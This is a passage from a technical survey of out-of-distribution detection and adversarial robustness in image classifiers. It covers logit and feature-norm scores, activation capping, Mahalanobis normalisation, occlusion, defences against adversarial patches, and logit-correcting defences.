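Each logit is a weighted sum of features, so it can be low because features with positive weights are weak or because features with negative weights are strong. To distinguish these causes, Dietterich and Guyer used photographs from PASCAL, which includes outlines of the objects. They trained on eight classes and held out seven others as new classes. For each known class, they blurred the objects heavily, left the backgrounds sharp, and recorded which activations fell and which rose. Features whose activations fall are ones that normally signal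 the object's presence, while those whose activations rise signal its absence.

They then examined the new-class picture with the lowest maximum logit. The table shows how much each kind of feature lowered that logit compared with an average picture of the predicted class.

| Weight for the predicted class | Features that signal the object's presence | Features that signal its absence |
|---|---|---|
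| Positive | 6.23 | 0.05 |
| Negative | 0.13 | 1.11 |

Missing evidence for the class accounts for 83% of the fall. Most of the rest comes from negatively weighted features that normally activate only weakly when the object is present. This picture is an extreme case, but positively weighted presence features also explained nearly all the variation in maximum logit across the 857 new-class pictures. Because blurring leaves the object's outline intact, the method can miss features that respond only to the outline.

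The familiar features were more active on the new-class pictures with the highest maximum logits than on an average known-class picture. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a new class that closely resembles a known one gets a confident wrong label. The maximum logit can't be used to identify such pictures as new, because no familiar feature is missing.

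Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that an attacker could easily make a foreign picture look known by raising a single class's logit. Making a known picture look foreign should be harder, since it may require lowering many logits. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues tested this in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023), using a network trained on 20 classes and treating 180 others as foreign. A single FGSM step could raise the median maximum logit of foreign pictures above the 99th percentile of the unattacked test set. No step they tried pushed the median for known pictures below the 1st percentile.

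Both attacks still worked against the detector. Its AUROC was 0.83 without attacks. An attacker using many small steps reduced it to 0.01 by raising the foreign pictures' logits and to 0.06 by lowering the known pictures' logits.

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, accept that logit-based detectors respond to missing features, but argue that the feature vector contains more information than these detectors use. According to their attenuation hypothesis, a class gives most features a weight close to zero so that features meant for other classes don't interfere, but these small weights also reduce the effect of unusual activity on the class's logit. If the activity is strong enough, it can still raise the logit and make an out-of-distribution image look like a confident example of the class.

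Their detector compares the features both before and after the weights act on them. For the predicted class m, it joins the feature vector h to the products of each feature and its weight, h ⊙ wₘ, to form one long vector C. The score is

S = λ · ½ (1 + cos(C, μₘ))

where λ is the maximum logit rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and μₘ is the average of C over correctly classified training images of class m. For one ImageNet class, 40 known pictures had an average logit of 8.96. The foreign pictures that the network most confidently assigned to the class averaged 8.14, which is nearly as high. Their COSTARR scores were much further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369.

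The two hypotheses are compatible, because a picture can both lack familiar features and have strange ones. The maximum logit mostly reflects the lack of familiar features. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) provides further evidence that the part of h that doesn't affect the maximum logit is useful. It splits h into a component along the predicted class's weight vector and a remainder at right angles to it. On clean pictures of a class, the remainder tends to point in a characteristic direction, and on foreign pictures it doesn't. Adding a score for this direction to the energy score raised the average AUROC over five combinations of network and dataset from 80.6% to 84.9%. The maximum logit alone scored 81.0%.

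### Three simple scores

Three detection scores use the weaker response to out-of-distribution images: the maximum logit (maxₖ zₖ), the energy score (−E = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)) and the feature norm (‖h‖). With each score, a detector flags an image when the value is below a threshold.

Without biases, the logit of class k is ‖h‖ ‖wₖ‖ cos θₖ, where θₖ is the angle between the feature vector h and the class's weight vector wₖ. The maximum logit can therefore be low because h is short or because it points away from every class's weight vector, but the feature norm ‖h‖ measures only the length.

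The norm also depends on where in the network one measures it. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that foreign pictures strongly activated the last block of a CIFAR-10 network but only weakly activated the block before it. Their score, FeatureNorm, takes the length of each channel's grid of positive activations and averages these lengths over the M channels in a block:

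FeatureNorm = (1/M) Σₘ √(Σ_{w,h} max(zₘ(w,h), 0)²)

Here zₘ(w,h) is the activation of channel m at position (w,h), not a logit. Yu and colleagues chose a block without using any out-of-distribution images. They cut training images into nine tiles, shuffled the tiles, and picked the block whose norm fell most on the shuffled images.

The miss rate is the share of foreign images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of clean ones. On a Wide Residual Network trained on CIFAR-10, FeatureNorm had an average miss rate of 13.5% over six foreign datasets, compared with 28.7% for energy. FeatureNorm was less reliable on photographs of places, which are about as complex as CIFAR-10 pictures. On ResNet-18, a smaller network, the miss rate for these photographs was 62.5% with FeatureNorm and 43.7% with energy.

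*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared detectors on 44 ImageNet networks, using the same five out-of-distribution datasets throughout. The table gives average miss rates, in percent, for a few of those networks and for all 44. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional design, and ViT is a transformer.

| Network | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, first trained on a larger ImageNet | 41.7 | 37.3 | 40.1 |
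| ConvNeXt-B, trained on standard ImageNet only | 61.4 | 70.2 | 90.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 75.8 | 95.9 |
| ViT-L/16, first trained on a larger ImageNet | 40.2 | 30.0 | 29.4 |
| Average of 44 networks | 52.7 | 49.0 | 53.0 |

On this ResNet-50, energy was no better than a random score, which would miss 95% of foreign images at this threshold. The two ConvNeXt rows show that training matters as much as design. Training on the larger dataset improved detection with all three scores, although that dataset may have included some of the supposedly foreign classes. On average, raw logits do only slightly better than softmax confidence, and energy has no advantage over it.

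### Foreign images with unusually large activations

Some out-of-distribution images produce a few very large activations. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) measured the average activation of each unit in the penultimate layer of an older ResNet-50. The averages were nearly the same for every unit on ImageNet images but varied widely on iNaturalist photographs of plants, with sharp peaks in some units.

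This is compatible with a weaker overall response. Suppose a clean image activates 100 features at 0.4 each, while an out-of-distribution image activates 95 of them at 0.1 and the other five at 2. The out-of-distribution average is 0.195, less than half the clean one, but the activation vector is slightly longer, at 4.6 against 4.0. A study that counts active features and one that measures vector length could reach opposite conclusions about the same images.

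Sun and colleagues cap every activation at a value c before computing the logits:

h̄ⱼ = min(hⱼ, c)

With c = 1, the clean vector in the example is unchanged, while the foreign one shrinks to 2.4. On the real network, they set c so that 90% of clean activations were below it. The average miss rate of the energy score fell from 58.4% to 31.4%, and classification accuracy fell from 75.1% to 73.8%. A much lower cap, at the 65th percentile, also removed useful activity, and the miss rate rose to 74.6%.

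Batch normalisation is one possible cause of the peaks. It rescales each unit using the mean and variance of its activations on training images, which can differ greatly from those on out-of-distribution images. When Sun and colleagues recomputed these statistics on a batch of out-of-distribution images, the peaks disappeared and the energy score's AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 90.0% to 99.6%. But networks with two other kinds of normalisation had similarly erratic activations, so batch normalisation can't be the only cause.

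Capping also doesn't work reliably on every network. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, it raised the energy score's miss rate on the CIFAR-10 Wide Residual Network from 28.7% to 86.2%.

A more general objection is that ReLU networks can have arbitrarily high activations far from the training data, which Sun and colleagues note was shown by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf in 2019. This is because these networks are made of linear pieces. If one multiplies an image's pixel values by a growing factor α, the network eventually stays on a single piece, where each logit has the form αaₖ + cₖ. If one class has the largest slope aₖ, its lead grows without limit and its probability tends to one.

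Kang and colleagues instead studied out-of-distribution images with ordinary pixel values but activations in unfamiliar directions. If the layers shrink such activations tenfold, an input a hundred times larger can still produce features ten times longer than normal. Real photographs have a limited range of pixel values, so the drift towards a constant output matters more for them, but this drift does not guarantee low confidence on every possible input.

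### Peaks that pooling hides

The activations in ReAct are averages. In most modern image classifiers, each channel of the last block is a grid, and the network reduces it to its mean before computing the logits. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) argues that averaging discards useful information. In a 7 × 7 grid, one activation of 7 among 48 zeros has the same mean, 0.14, as 49 equal activations of 0.14. The first grid could come from a feature found clearly in one place, and the second from a faint response everywhere. The two grids differ in their maxima (7 and 0.14) and standard deviations (0.99 and 0).

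DAVIS has two versions. One replaces each channel's mean μ with its maximum m, and the other adds a multiple of the standard deviation σ to the mean:

h = m  or  h = μ + γσ

The constant γ sets the weight of the spread. Other detectors can use the new vector in place of the old one. For the energy score, DAVIS passes the new vector through the classifier's existing last layer and computes the energy from the resulting logits.

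On a CIFAR-10 network, channel maxima consistently differed more between clean pictures and textures than channel means did. DAVIS uses these maxima, which are generally higher on clean images. This complements ReAct, which caps large values in a few channels that have high averages on out-of-distribution images.

The largest published gain is on Swin-B, an ImageNet transformer, with a detector that measures the distance to the nearest clean feature vectors. Adding the standard deviation reduced the detector's average miss rate over five out-of-distribution datasets from 69.1% to 37.2%, while using the maximum alone reduced it only to 66.7%. The best earlier method in the comparison missed 49.6%, so DAVIS missed about a quarter fewer. The miss rate fell from 54.5% to 17.7% on textures, but only from 81.0% to 66.2% on places. On ResNet-50, the miss rate with DAVIS was about 8% lower, in relative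 terms, than with the best earlier method.

### When a small norm makes an image look normal

Short feature vectors help a detector that looks for low logits, but they can mislead one that measures distance. The Mahalanobis detector describes each class by its mean feature vector μ_c and uses one covariance matrix Σ, which records how features vary around those means, for all classes. An image's distance from class c is

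d_c = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

and the detector flags the image if even the nearest class is too far away. Müller and Hein found that on many networks this distance mostly followed the length of h. Images with short vectors scored as normal, whether they were clean or foreign.

The problem arises when feature lengths differ greatly between and within classes. Suppose one class has its mean at (3, 0), another has its mean at (20, 0), and the shared variance is 16 in every direction. A foreign image at (0, 3) is perpendicular to both class means, but its distance from the first class is only 18/16, or 1.1. A clean member of the second class at (26, 5) has a distance of 61/16, or 3.8, so it appears more foreign than the image at (0, 3).

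Plain-coloured pictures contain little for the network to respond to, so their features are small, and the Mahalanobis detector often accepts them as in-distribution. On a CLIP-trained transformer, the detector failed 14 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, where failing a test meant missing at least 10% of its images.

To fix this, Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. In the example, the foreign image is now at (0, 1), the clean one is at (0.98, 0.19) and both class means are at (1, 0), so the foreign image has by far the larger distance. On the CLIP-trained transformer, the normalised detector passed all 17 tests. Its average miss rate over the 44 networks was 34.9%, compared with 42.5% without normalisation, and on 30 of them it was the best of all the methods tested. It did not improve results on three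 networks, two of which belong to a family whose feature lengths were already well behaved.

Removing the features' length can improve detection on one dataset and worsen it on another. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divided the features by ‖h‖^α, where α = 0 keeps the full length and α = 1 removes it. On CIFAR-10, removing the length raised the average AUROC of seven detectors from 87.1% to 91.3%. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, removing it reduced the energy score's AUROC from 87.5% to 64.9%. Their own detector, which measures the curvature of the energy as a function of the features, worked best with α near 1 on CIFAR and near 0.2 on ImageNet.

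Park and colleagues conclude that length carries useful information on more varied datasets. The effect of removing that information also depends on the score. On ImageNet-200, full normalisation removed the same information about length but barely changed softmax confidence, which went from 87.4% to 87.7%. Energy probably behaves differently because normalised features give small logits, which changes what it measures. If the top logit is 1.5 and the other 199 are 0, the top class contributes only 2% of the sum in the energy formula, so the energy mostly reflects the other classes. With ten classes it would contribute a third, which may be why full normalisation did not cause the same damage on CIFAR-10.

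## Occluded images and adversarial patches

Covering part of an image with something plain, such as a hand or a black square, removes some of the evidence for the true class. An adversarial patch, a small region whose pixels an attacker has optimised, also hides part of the image, but it adds evidence for another class.

The difference is easiest to see one position at a time. ResNet-50 averages a 7 × 7 grid of 49 feature vectors before computing the logits. Both steps are linear, so computing a set of logits at every position and then averaging them gives the same result. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, call these local logits. With n positions, the logit of class k is

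zₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ zₖ(i)

where zₖ(i) is the local logit at position i.

In a made-up example, a dog fills 20 of the 49 positions in a photograph, 12 on its body and 8 on its face. The local logit for "dog" is 20 at all 20 positions, and the local logit for "wolf" is 22 at the 12 body positions. All other local logits are 0. Averaged over the 49 positions, the dog logit is 400/49, or 8.2, and the wolf logit is 264/49, or 5.4. If a black square over the face sets the local logits there to zero, the dog logit falls to 4.9 while the wolf logit stays at 5.4, so the network classifies the image as "wolf".

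In the covered picture, the maximum logit has fallen from 8.2 to 5.4 and no logit has risen. A clean photograph of a smaller dog, filling 13 positions, would have a maximum of 5.3, so a detector that flags the covered picture for its low maximum logit would also flag the small dog. This may be why Introspection-Net did so poorly on occluded digits.

### Plain covers on photographs

In *Boosting Occluded Image Classification via Subspace Decomposition Based Estimation of Deep Features*, Cen and Wang (2020) used the ImageNet network ResNet-152 to compare the feature vectors of an example photograph with and without a cover. Covering 5% of the picture changed about 95% of the features. The distance between the two vectors, each scaled to length 1, was close to 0.5.

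Two vectors of length 1 that lie 0.5 apart have a cosine of 1 − 0.5²/2 = 0.875, an angle of 29 degrees. If the original length stayed the same, the covered picture's vector would keep seven-eighths of its component in the original direction, and a class whose weights point that way would lose only an eighth of its logit. Scaling the vectors to length 1 hides any change in length, so the real loss could be larger or smaller.

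Cen and Wang also found that the shifts caused by a given cover lie in a few directions, mostly different from those used to represent clean pictures. They estimated these directions from pairs of covered and uncovered pictures and subtracted the shift. With 20% of each ImageNet picture covered, this raised accuracy by about 22%.

Confidence in the correct class often drops sharply at one point instead of declining steadily as more of the image is covered. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (2020) measured this confidence as the visible part of a picture shrank in steps. Most pictures had one sharp drop between two consecutive sizes. The largest drop was about 0.62 for greyscale pictures, and it averaged 0.72 with a different training method. The size at which it occurred varied between pictures, so an average over many pictures can suggest a gradual decline even if confidence for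 most of them is either high or low.

The effect of occlusion depends on what is hidden as well as how much. *What You See Is What You Classify* (2022) describes a network that learns to draw masks around objects in photographs. VGG-16 stayed very confident when the mask left the target object visible, but became uncertain under masks made for other classes. Real occlusion can be harder to handle than solid squares. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (2024) reports that models were much less accurate than people when objects were seen through gaps in fences or leaves, especially convolutional networks. Training can improve robustness to some extent. *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) covered up to 80% of each ImageNet image with random squares and found that two data augmentation methods each made ResNet-50 more robust.

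A plain cover can also add evidence, as an adversarial patch does. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) blacked out 75 squares of 16 × 16 pixels, about 38% of a 224 × 224 picture. ResNet-50 tended to predict "crossword puzzle" or "jigsaw puzzle", which scattered black squares resemble. ViT-S, a transformer, kept its original prediction or made a reasonable one, but the squares were deleted from its input instead of blackened, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture. Covering part of an image can also raise a class's score by hiding a competing class. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), sliding a mask across a photograph lowered the score for "tiger cat" in some places and raised it in others.

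### Why a small patch needs large values

Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify the dog photograph as a toaster, using a patch that affects a single background position. The toaster's logit must exceed 8.2, so its local logit at that position must exceed 400, twenty times the dog's highest local logit. If the patch could affect all 49 positions, a local logit just above 8.2 at each would be enough.

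This is the argument behind PatchGuard. The receptive field of a local feature is the part of the picture that can influence it. If receptive fields are small, a patch reaches few positions and can win only with abnormally large values there. The number of positions it reaches along each side of the grid is at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

where p is the patch's width, r the width of the receptive field and s the distance between neighbouring fields, all in pixels, and the brackets mean rounding up. A patch covering 3% of a 224 × 224 picture is about 39 pixels wide. With r = 17 and s = 8, w is 7, in a grid 26 positions wide. ResNet-50 has r = 483 and s = 32, which gives 17, more than the whole width of its grid.

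Xiang and colleagues tested such a patch on ResNet-50 with 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The share of positions whose highest local logit belonged to a wrong class rose only from 59.9% to 84.4%, but the network misclassified 99.9% of the photographs because the patch also produced extremely large local logits for the wrong class, which dominated the average.

The defence uses BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 with small receptive fields. For each class, it sets negative local logits to zero, deletes the w × w window with the most evidence for that class, and adds up the remaining logits. The deleted window is either the one the patch controls or another with at least as much evidence, so a wrong class ends up with no more than the evidence it had outside the patch.

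The true class can lose two windows, one to the patch and one to the deletion. If it still scores higher than every other class for every possible patch position, the answer is provably safe. For patches of up to 3% of the picture, the proof covered 83.0% of pictures in a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but 19.7% in the full thousand-class set. Accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures was 54.1%, because a network limited to 17-pixel pieces is a weaker classifier.

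### Feature norms at the patch

ResNet-50's receptive fields are larger than the input image, so the argument does not strictly apply to it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* that it still holds approximately. (They are not the group behind FeatureNorm.) Pixels near the centre of a receptive field influence the feature far more than those at the edge, with influence falling off roughly as a bell curve. A patch's effect is therefore concentrated around its position, even in a network with large receptive fields.

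They studied universal patches, which an attacker optimises to work on any picture and in any place. For each picture they divided the largest change in a local feature vector by the average length of the clean vectors:

R = maxᵢ ‖f̂ᵢ − fᵢ‖ / meanᵢ ‖fᵢ‖

Here fᵢ and f̂ᵢ are the feature vectors at position i before and after adding the patch. With a patch covering 5% of the picture, the average R at the end of ResNet-50's four stages was 1.05, 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39, so the disturbance grew with depth. The measured width of the effective fields implied that a successful patch should produce an R of at least 2.2 in the last layer, and 99.2% of the pictures exceeded this.

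The defence clips any local vector longer than α times the average length for that picture, shortening it without changing its direction. The table gives accuracy in percent with α = 1.1. The attacker optimised the patches against the clipped network.

| Network | Clean, no clipping | Patched, no clipping | Clean, clipped | Patched, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 0.3 | 73.3 | 59.5 |
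| Inception-V3 | 77.9 | 0.3 | 74.3 | 59.0 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.6 | 4.8 | 65.5 | 48.9 |

This is better evidence than the norms alone, because it shows that most attacks fail without the long vectors. Some still succeed, including one on a photograph of chocolate sauce, whose smooth surface probably gave short feature vectors that even a clipped patch could outweigh. A patch limited in magnitude can succeed when the evidence for the true class is weak, and placing the patch over the object weakens that evidence.

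Patch shape also affects accuracy. With α = 1.0, accuracy was 58.3% against square patches and 55.4% against patches four times as wide as they were high, which spread their effect over more positions. Accuracy fell to 50.6% when the attacker made a separate patch for each image, a case the theory doesn't cover. The same group continued this work in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (2025).

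### Over-activation, from street scenes to robots

To compare the effects of covering part of an image and attacking the network fairly, plain and adversarial patches must be the same size. *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison on networks that label every pixel of a street scene and networks that locate objects in photographs. The scores below run from 0 to 1. For the first three networks, they measure how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, and for the others, how accurately the network finds objects.

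| Network | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet (street scenes) | 0.778 | 0.761 | 0.532 |
| BiseNet (street scenes) | 0.687 | 0.653 | 0.220 |
| ICNet (street scenes) | 0.785 | 0.746 | 0.430 |
| Faster R-CNN (objects) | 0.357 | 0.308 | 0.164 |
| SSD (objects) | 0.264 | 0.215 | 0.072 |
| RetinaNet (objects) | 0.359 | 0.308 | 0.283 |

The street-scene scores exclude the pixels under the patch, so drops in those scores come from errors elsewhere in the image. The random patch lowered BiseNet's score by 0.034, and the adversarial patch lowered it by 0.467. On RetinaNet, the adversarial patch did little more damage than the random one.

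To find over-activation, Rossolini and colleagues convert every activation h into a z-score, (h − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its channel on clean images. They then average over neighbouring positions, which weakens isolated peaks but preserves contiguous areas of high activation. Early layers located the patch precisely but also responded to ordinary objects. Deeper layers located it less precisely but distinguished it better from ordinary objects, because most of the responses to those objects had faded by then.

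They also made patches with a penalty for over-activation. As the penalty grew, the activations shrank and the patches lost their effect. Attackers who targeted the detector faced the same trade-off on DDRNet, where patches that escaped detection did no harm. With printed patches, the detector's AUROC was 0.986 on Faster R-CNN and 0.987 on RetinaNet. However, the patched and clean photographs came from different collections, which may have made them easier to separate.

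*LanCe* (2019) described adversarial patches as meaningless patterns that cause abnormal activations. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that the features that contribute most to the prediction are concentrated in the attacked region, which makes patch attacks easy to detect.

*Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to two robot-control models, π0.5 and SmolVLA, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Although they trained it only on clean runs, several of its features switched on and off with the patch. The defence subtracts part of the contribution of one of these features, only when a linear detector on the model's activations signals an attack.

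On π0.5, the detector caught 82% to 85% of the attacked moments, with false alarms on less than 1% of the clean ones. When the patch appeared ten times per run, subtracting the feature raised the share of completed tasks from 26.0% to 32.4%. The other three gains were between 1.0 and 2.4 percentage points. With 500 runs per setting, only the largest gain exceeds two standard errors, assuming the runs are independent.

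Subtracting the feature all the time reduced π0.5's success rate without an attack from 54.4% to 35.2%, so the model also needs this feature, or something that overlaps with it, for ordinary tasks. Detecting a patch inside these models appears to be much easier than undoing its effect, though Horiba and colleagues used one patch per model and left unseen attacks to later research.

### Do patches work by promotion?

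A long feature vector at the patch may reflect suppression of the true class as well as promotion of the target. In the calculation by Yu and colleagues, the most efficient change points halfway between the target's weight vector and the reverse of the true class's. If the two weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, half of the attacker's gain comes from suppressing the true class, as in the DeepFool calculation.

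The local logits in PatchGuard are more direct evidence, since the extreme values belonged to the wrong class. But the published histogram includes only values above 20, so it doesn't show how far the patch lowered the true class's logits. Xiang and colleagues set negative local logits to zero because an attacker could use them to lower the true class's score.

If the attacked region promotes the target, covering it should lower the target's logit. Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, using attacked pictures that contained a second object in the background, such as a vehicle behind a dog. They painted the visible part of that object white and left the main subject unchanged. ResNet-50's logit for the target fell in 1,143 of 1,163 pictures. The more of the object they hid, the further the logit fell (rank correlation 0.774).

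Of the 1,130 successful attacks, 597 (52.8%) lost the target prediction. The region therefore held evidence for the target, as promotion implies, but in nearly half the cases the rest of the image was enough to sustain that prediction. This is plausible because the attack had altered the whole image.

Two features of the test weaken it as evidence about attacks. In about half of the pictures, the background object really belonged to the target class, so hiding it would lower the target's logit even without an attack. When the object did not belong to that class, hiding it still removed the target prediction in 51.0% of successful attacks, so real target objects can't explain the whole effect. Jiang and colleagues also did not whiten an equal area elsewhere in the picture, which would have shown how much any white patch lowers the target's logit.

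None of this applies directly to attacks that make small changes everywhere. In the dog example, such an attack could make "toaster" the top class with a toaster logit of 8.3 at every position, well below the 20 that the dog produces, and no position would stand out. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) found both promotion and suppression in such attacks.

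## Attacks that raise the logits

Attacked MNIST digits had lower logits than clean ones, but two other studies from 2019 found that attacks can raise logits. Li, Xie and colleagues found in *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* that an attack usually raised the mean logit of ImageNet photographs. Ozbulak and colleagues found that an attack that continues after fooling the classifier can raise the winning logit above that of any clean picture. Each group built a defence on its finding.

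### A higher mean on ImageNet

Li, Xie and colleagues attacked all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with untargeted PGD. The attack took 10 steps of 2/255 of the pixel range and changed no pixel by more than 16/255 of that range, or about 6%. For most photographs, the attack raised the average of the 1,000 logits.

We can infer little from a higher mean logit about the class predicted after the attack. Raising one logit by 20 adds only 0.02 to a mean over 1,000 classes, the same as raising every logit by 0.02. If the true class's logit also falls by 20, the mean doesn't change. A higher mean also isn't unique to attacks, since the house numbers that Liang and colleagues tested had a higher mean and a lower maximum than clean photographs.

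The result of Kunin and colleagues implies that a trained network's mean logit can still depend on its random starting weights. The same attack could therefore raise the mean logit on one network and lower it on another that differs only in those weights. Li, Xie and colleagues used ready-made networks and did not test this.

### Recovering the label from the logits

The study also uses a second network, the corrector, which is meant to recover the original label from the 1,000 logits alone. Its hidden layer computes 10,000 weighted sums of the logits and sets negative ones to zero. Its output layer combines these into 1,000 corrected logits. Li, Xie and colleagues trained it on clean and attacked versions of the 1.3 million ImageNet training photographs, with the true label as the target. They used the clean version 30% of the time so that the corrector would also learn to leave correct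 predictions unchanged.

The corrector was tested on 1,000 photographs, one per class, that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. PGD reduced the accuracy to zero, and the corrector recovered the right label for 75.4% of the attacked photographs. A corrector with a single layer recovered only 41.9%. With one layer, every corrected logit is a fixed weighted sum of the original logits, so the corrector can't treat a logit differently depending on the others. The full corrector can, because its hidden units switch on only for certain combinations of logits.

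On the full validation set, accuracy in percent was as follows.

| Network | Clean | Clean, corrected | Attacked | Attacked, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 73.5 | 69.4 | 0.04 | 67.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 73.9 | 0.00 | 72.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.5 | 72.2 | 0.01 | 88.3 |

The DenseNet result looks too good, because the corrected answers on attacked photographs were more accurate than the network's own answers on clean ones. Li, Xie and colleagues compare this to "label leaking", an effect known from networks trained on adversarial examples. Their attack requires the true label because it raises the loss for that label. Even when the network had already misclassified a photograph, the attack moved it away from the right class, and the corrector could detect which class that was.

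ResNet-50 seems to show the same effect. If the 75.4% recovery rate holds for all the photographs that the network classified correctly before the attack, they account for 57.4 of the 72.4 points in the table. The other 15 points must come from the 23.9% of photographs that it got wrong. The corrector therefore found the right label for about 63% of these after the attack, but for less than 2% of their clean versions by the same calculation. The 75.4% figure doesn't have this problem, because the true label and the original prediction are the same for photographs that the network classified correctly.

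Li, Xie and colleagues also trained correctors on three other attacks and tested each corrector on all four attacks. MIM is a version of BIM that carries momentum over from earlier steps. The table gives the percentage of labels recovered on the 1,000 photographs.

| Corrector trained on | Tested on PGD | Tested on MIM | Tested on DeepFool | Tested on Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.4 | 85.7 | 54.5 | 10.3 |
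| MIM | 70.3 | 87.8 | 52.7 | 9.1 |
| DeepFool | 0.0 | 0.1 | 76.1 | 19.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.4 | 5.2 | 73.5 | 66.8 |

Where each attack stops explains much of this. DeepFool leaves the true class just behind the predicted one, so a corrector can do well by switching to the second-ranked class when it is close. That rule fails on PGD, which continues for all 10 steps and can leave the true class far behind. The Carlini–Wagner attack here had a required margin of zero, so it too could stop near the boundary. Its corrector also reduced accuracy on clean photographs the most, from 100% to 82.8%, while the other three correctors left it at about 96% to 97%.

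### Supporting classes

To see which logits the corrector relied on, Li, Xie and colleagues calculated how its output responds to each input. Let g be the corrector, zₖ the original logit of class k, and i the true class. The score of class k is

Sₖ = ∂gᵢ/∂zₖ − (1/C) Σₗ ∂gₗ/∂zₖ

where C is the number of classes. The first term measures how much a small rise in zₖ raises the corrected logit of the true class, and the second how much it raises the average corrected logit. A class with a large Sₖ therefore helps the true class to pull ahead. For each photograph they listed the ten classes with the largest scores, and they called the ten that appeared most often across the photographs the supporting classes.

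For PGD, the same few top classes recurred across different photographs. On ResNet-50 the most frequent was "manhole cover", even for photographs whose true and wrong labels were unrelated to manholes. This class also lowered the average corrected logit the most on VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. For DeepFool, the top class on an individual photograph was always the true class, which fits the runner-up rule.

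As a check, they lowered the logits of the supporting classes by 20, and the corrector then almost always failed. This shows that the corrector depends on those logits. It is weaker evidence that the attack leaves a fingerprint in them, because 20 is an enormous drop for a logit and they don't report the effect of lowering ten other classes instead. A large Sₖ also shows that the corrector is sensitive to a logit, not that the attack moved that logit far.

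They then measured the overlap between the supporting classes of different attacks with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical frequency distributions. It was 0.97 for PGD and MIM, whose correctors transfer well to each other, and 0.86 for PGD and Carlini–Wagner, whose correctors don't. But the coefficient is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why the PGD corrector recovers 54.5% of photographs attacked with DeepFool while the DeepFool corrector recovers none attacked with PGD.

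Supporting classes also differ from the classes that networks assign to attacked pictures, though those can recur too. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes an untargeted attack that passes pictures through a small image filter. At one setting, 39.1% of its successes against an ImageNet ResNet were classified as "window screen", whereas an even spread would give each class 0.1%. With gradient attacks, the resulting class depends more on the picture. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) studied PGD and Carlini–Wagner pictures that also fooled a network other than the one used to make them. About 71% were assigned to one of the five classes that the network had ranked highest for the original photograph, and most pictures of dogs were classified as another breed.

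### Attacks that continue after success

A rise in the winning logit is much easier to interpret than a rise in the mean. In Ozbulak and colleagues' arctic fox example, the clean photograph had a top logit of about 20 and a runner-up of about 5. The three versions classified as "radio" had top logits of about 100, 500 and 4,000, while their runners-up reached only 10, 12 and 40. The attacks promoted the radio logit far above its values on clean photographs. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem, 2018) reports that the highest radio logit in the ImageNet validation set was about 23, and the highest logit for any class about 52.

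They call such pictures over-optimised. The most extreme ones came from an attack that followed the gradient of the target's logit directly and could change the picture by any amount, as long as it remained a valid image. Their logits are therefore a poor guide to those that an attack with a tight pixel bound would produce.

The 2019 study followed 1,000 pictures through 100 steps of targeted BIM and Carlini–Wagner attacks. Confidence reached 100% within a few steps, and the top logit kept climbing afterwards. It climbed further under Carlini–Wagner, which was set to require a margin of 40, than under BIM. BIM uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so it can't put more of the change into the pixels that matter most.

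An attacker has a reason to keep optimising after the model's confidence stops changing, because the picture can become more likely to fool other models. In the 2018 experiments, pictures made to fool VGG-16 became more likely to fool ResNet-50 as optimisation continued, long after VGG-16's confidence had levelled off. A variant of the attack raised the logits of two wrong classes together. This kept the confidence at around 0.6, so the picture looked uncertain even as both logits rose far above the rest.

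### A threshold from quartiles

If no clean picture has such a high logit, a simple cut-off should catch over-optimised ones. Ozbulak and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each class, because clean logits vary widely between classes and networks:

1. Collect the winning logits of all training pictures that the network correctly assigns to class c.
2. Find the first quartile Q₁, which a quarter of these logits fall below, and the third quartile Q₃, which three-quarters fall below.
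3. Subtract to get the interquartile range, IQR = Q₃ − Q₁, which is the width of the middle half.
4. Set the threshold T_c = Q₃ + k · IQR, where k is a constant.
5. Flag a new picture if the network assigns it to class c with a logit above T_c.

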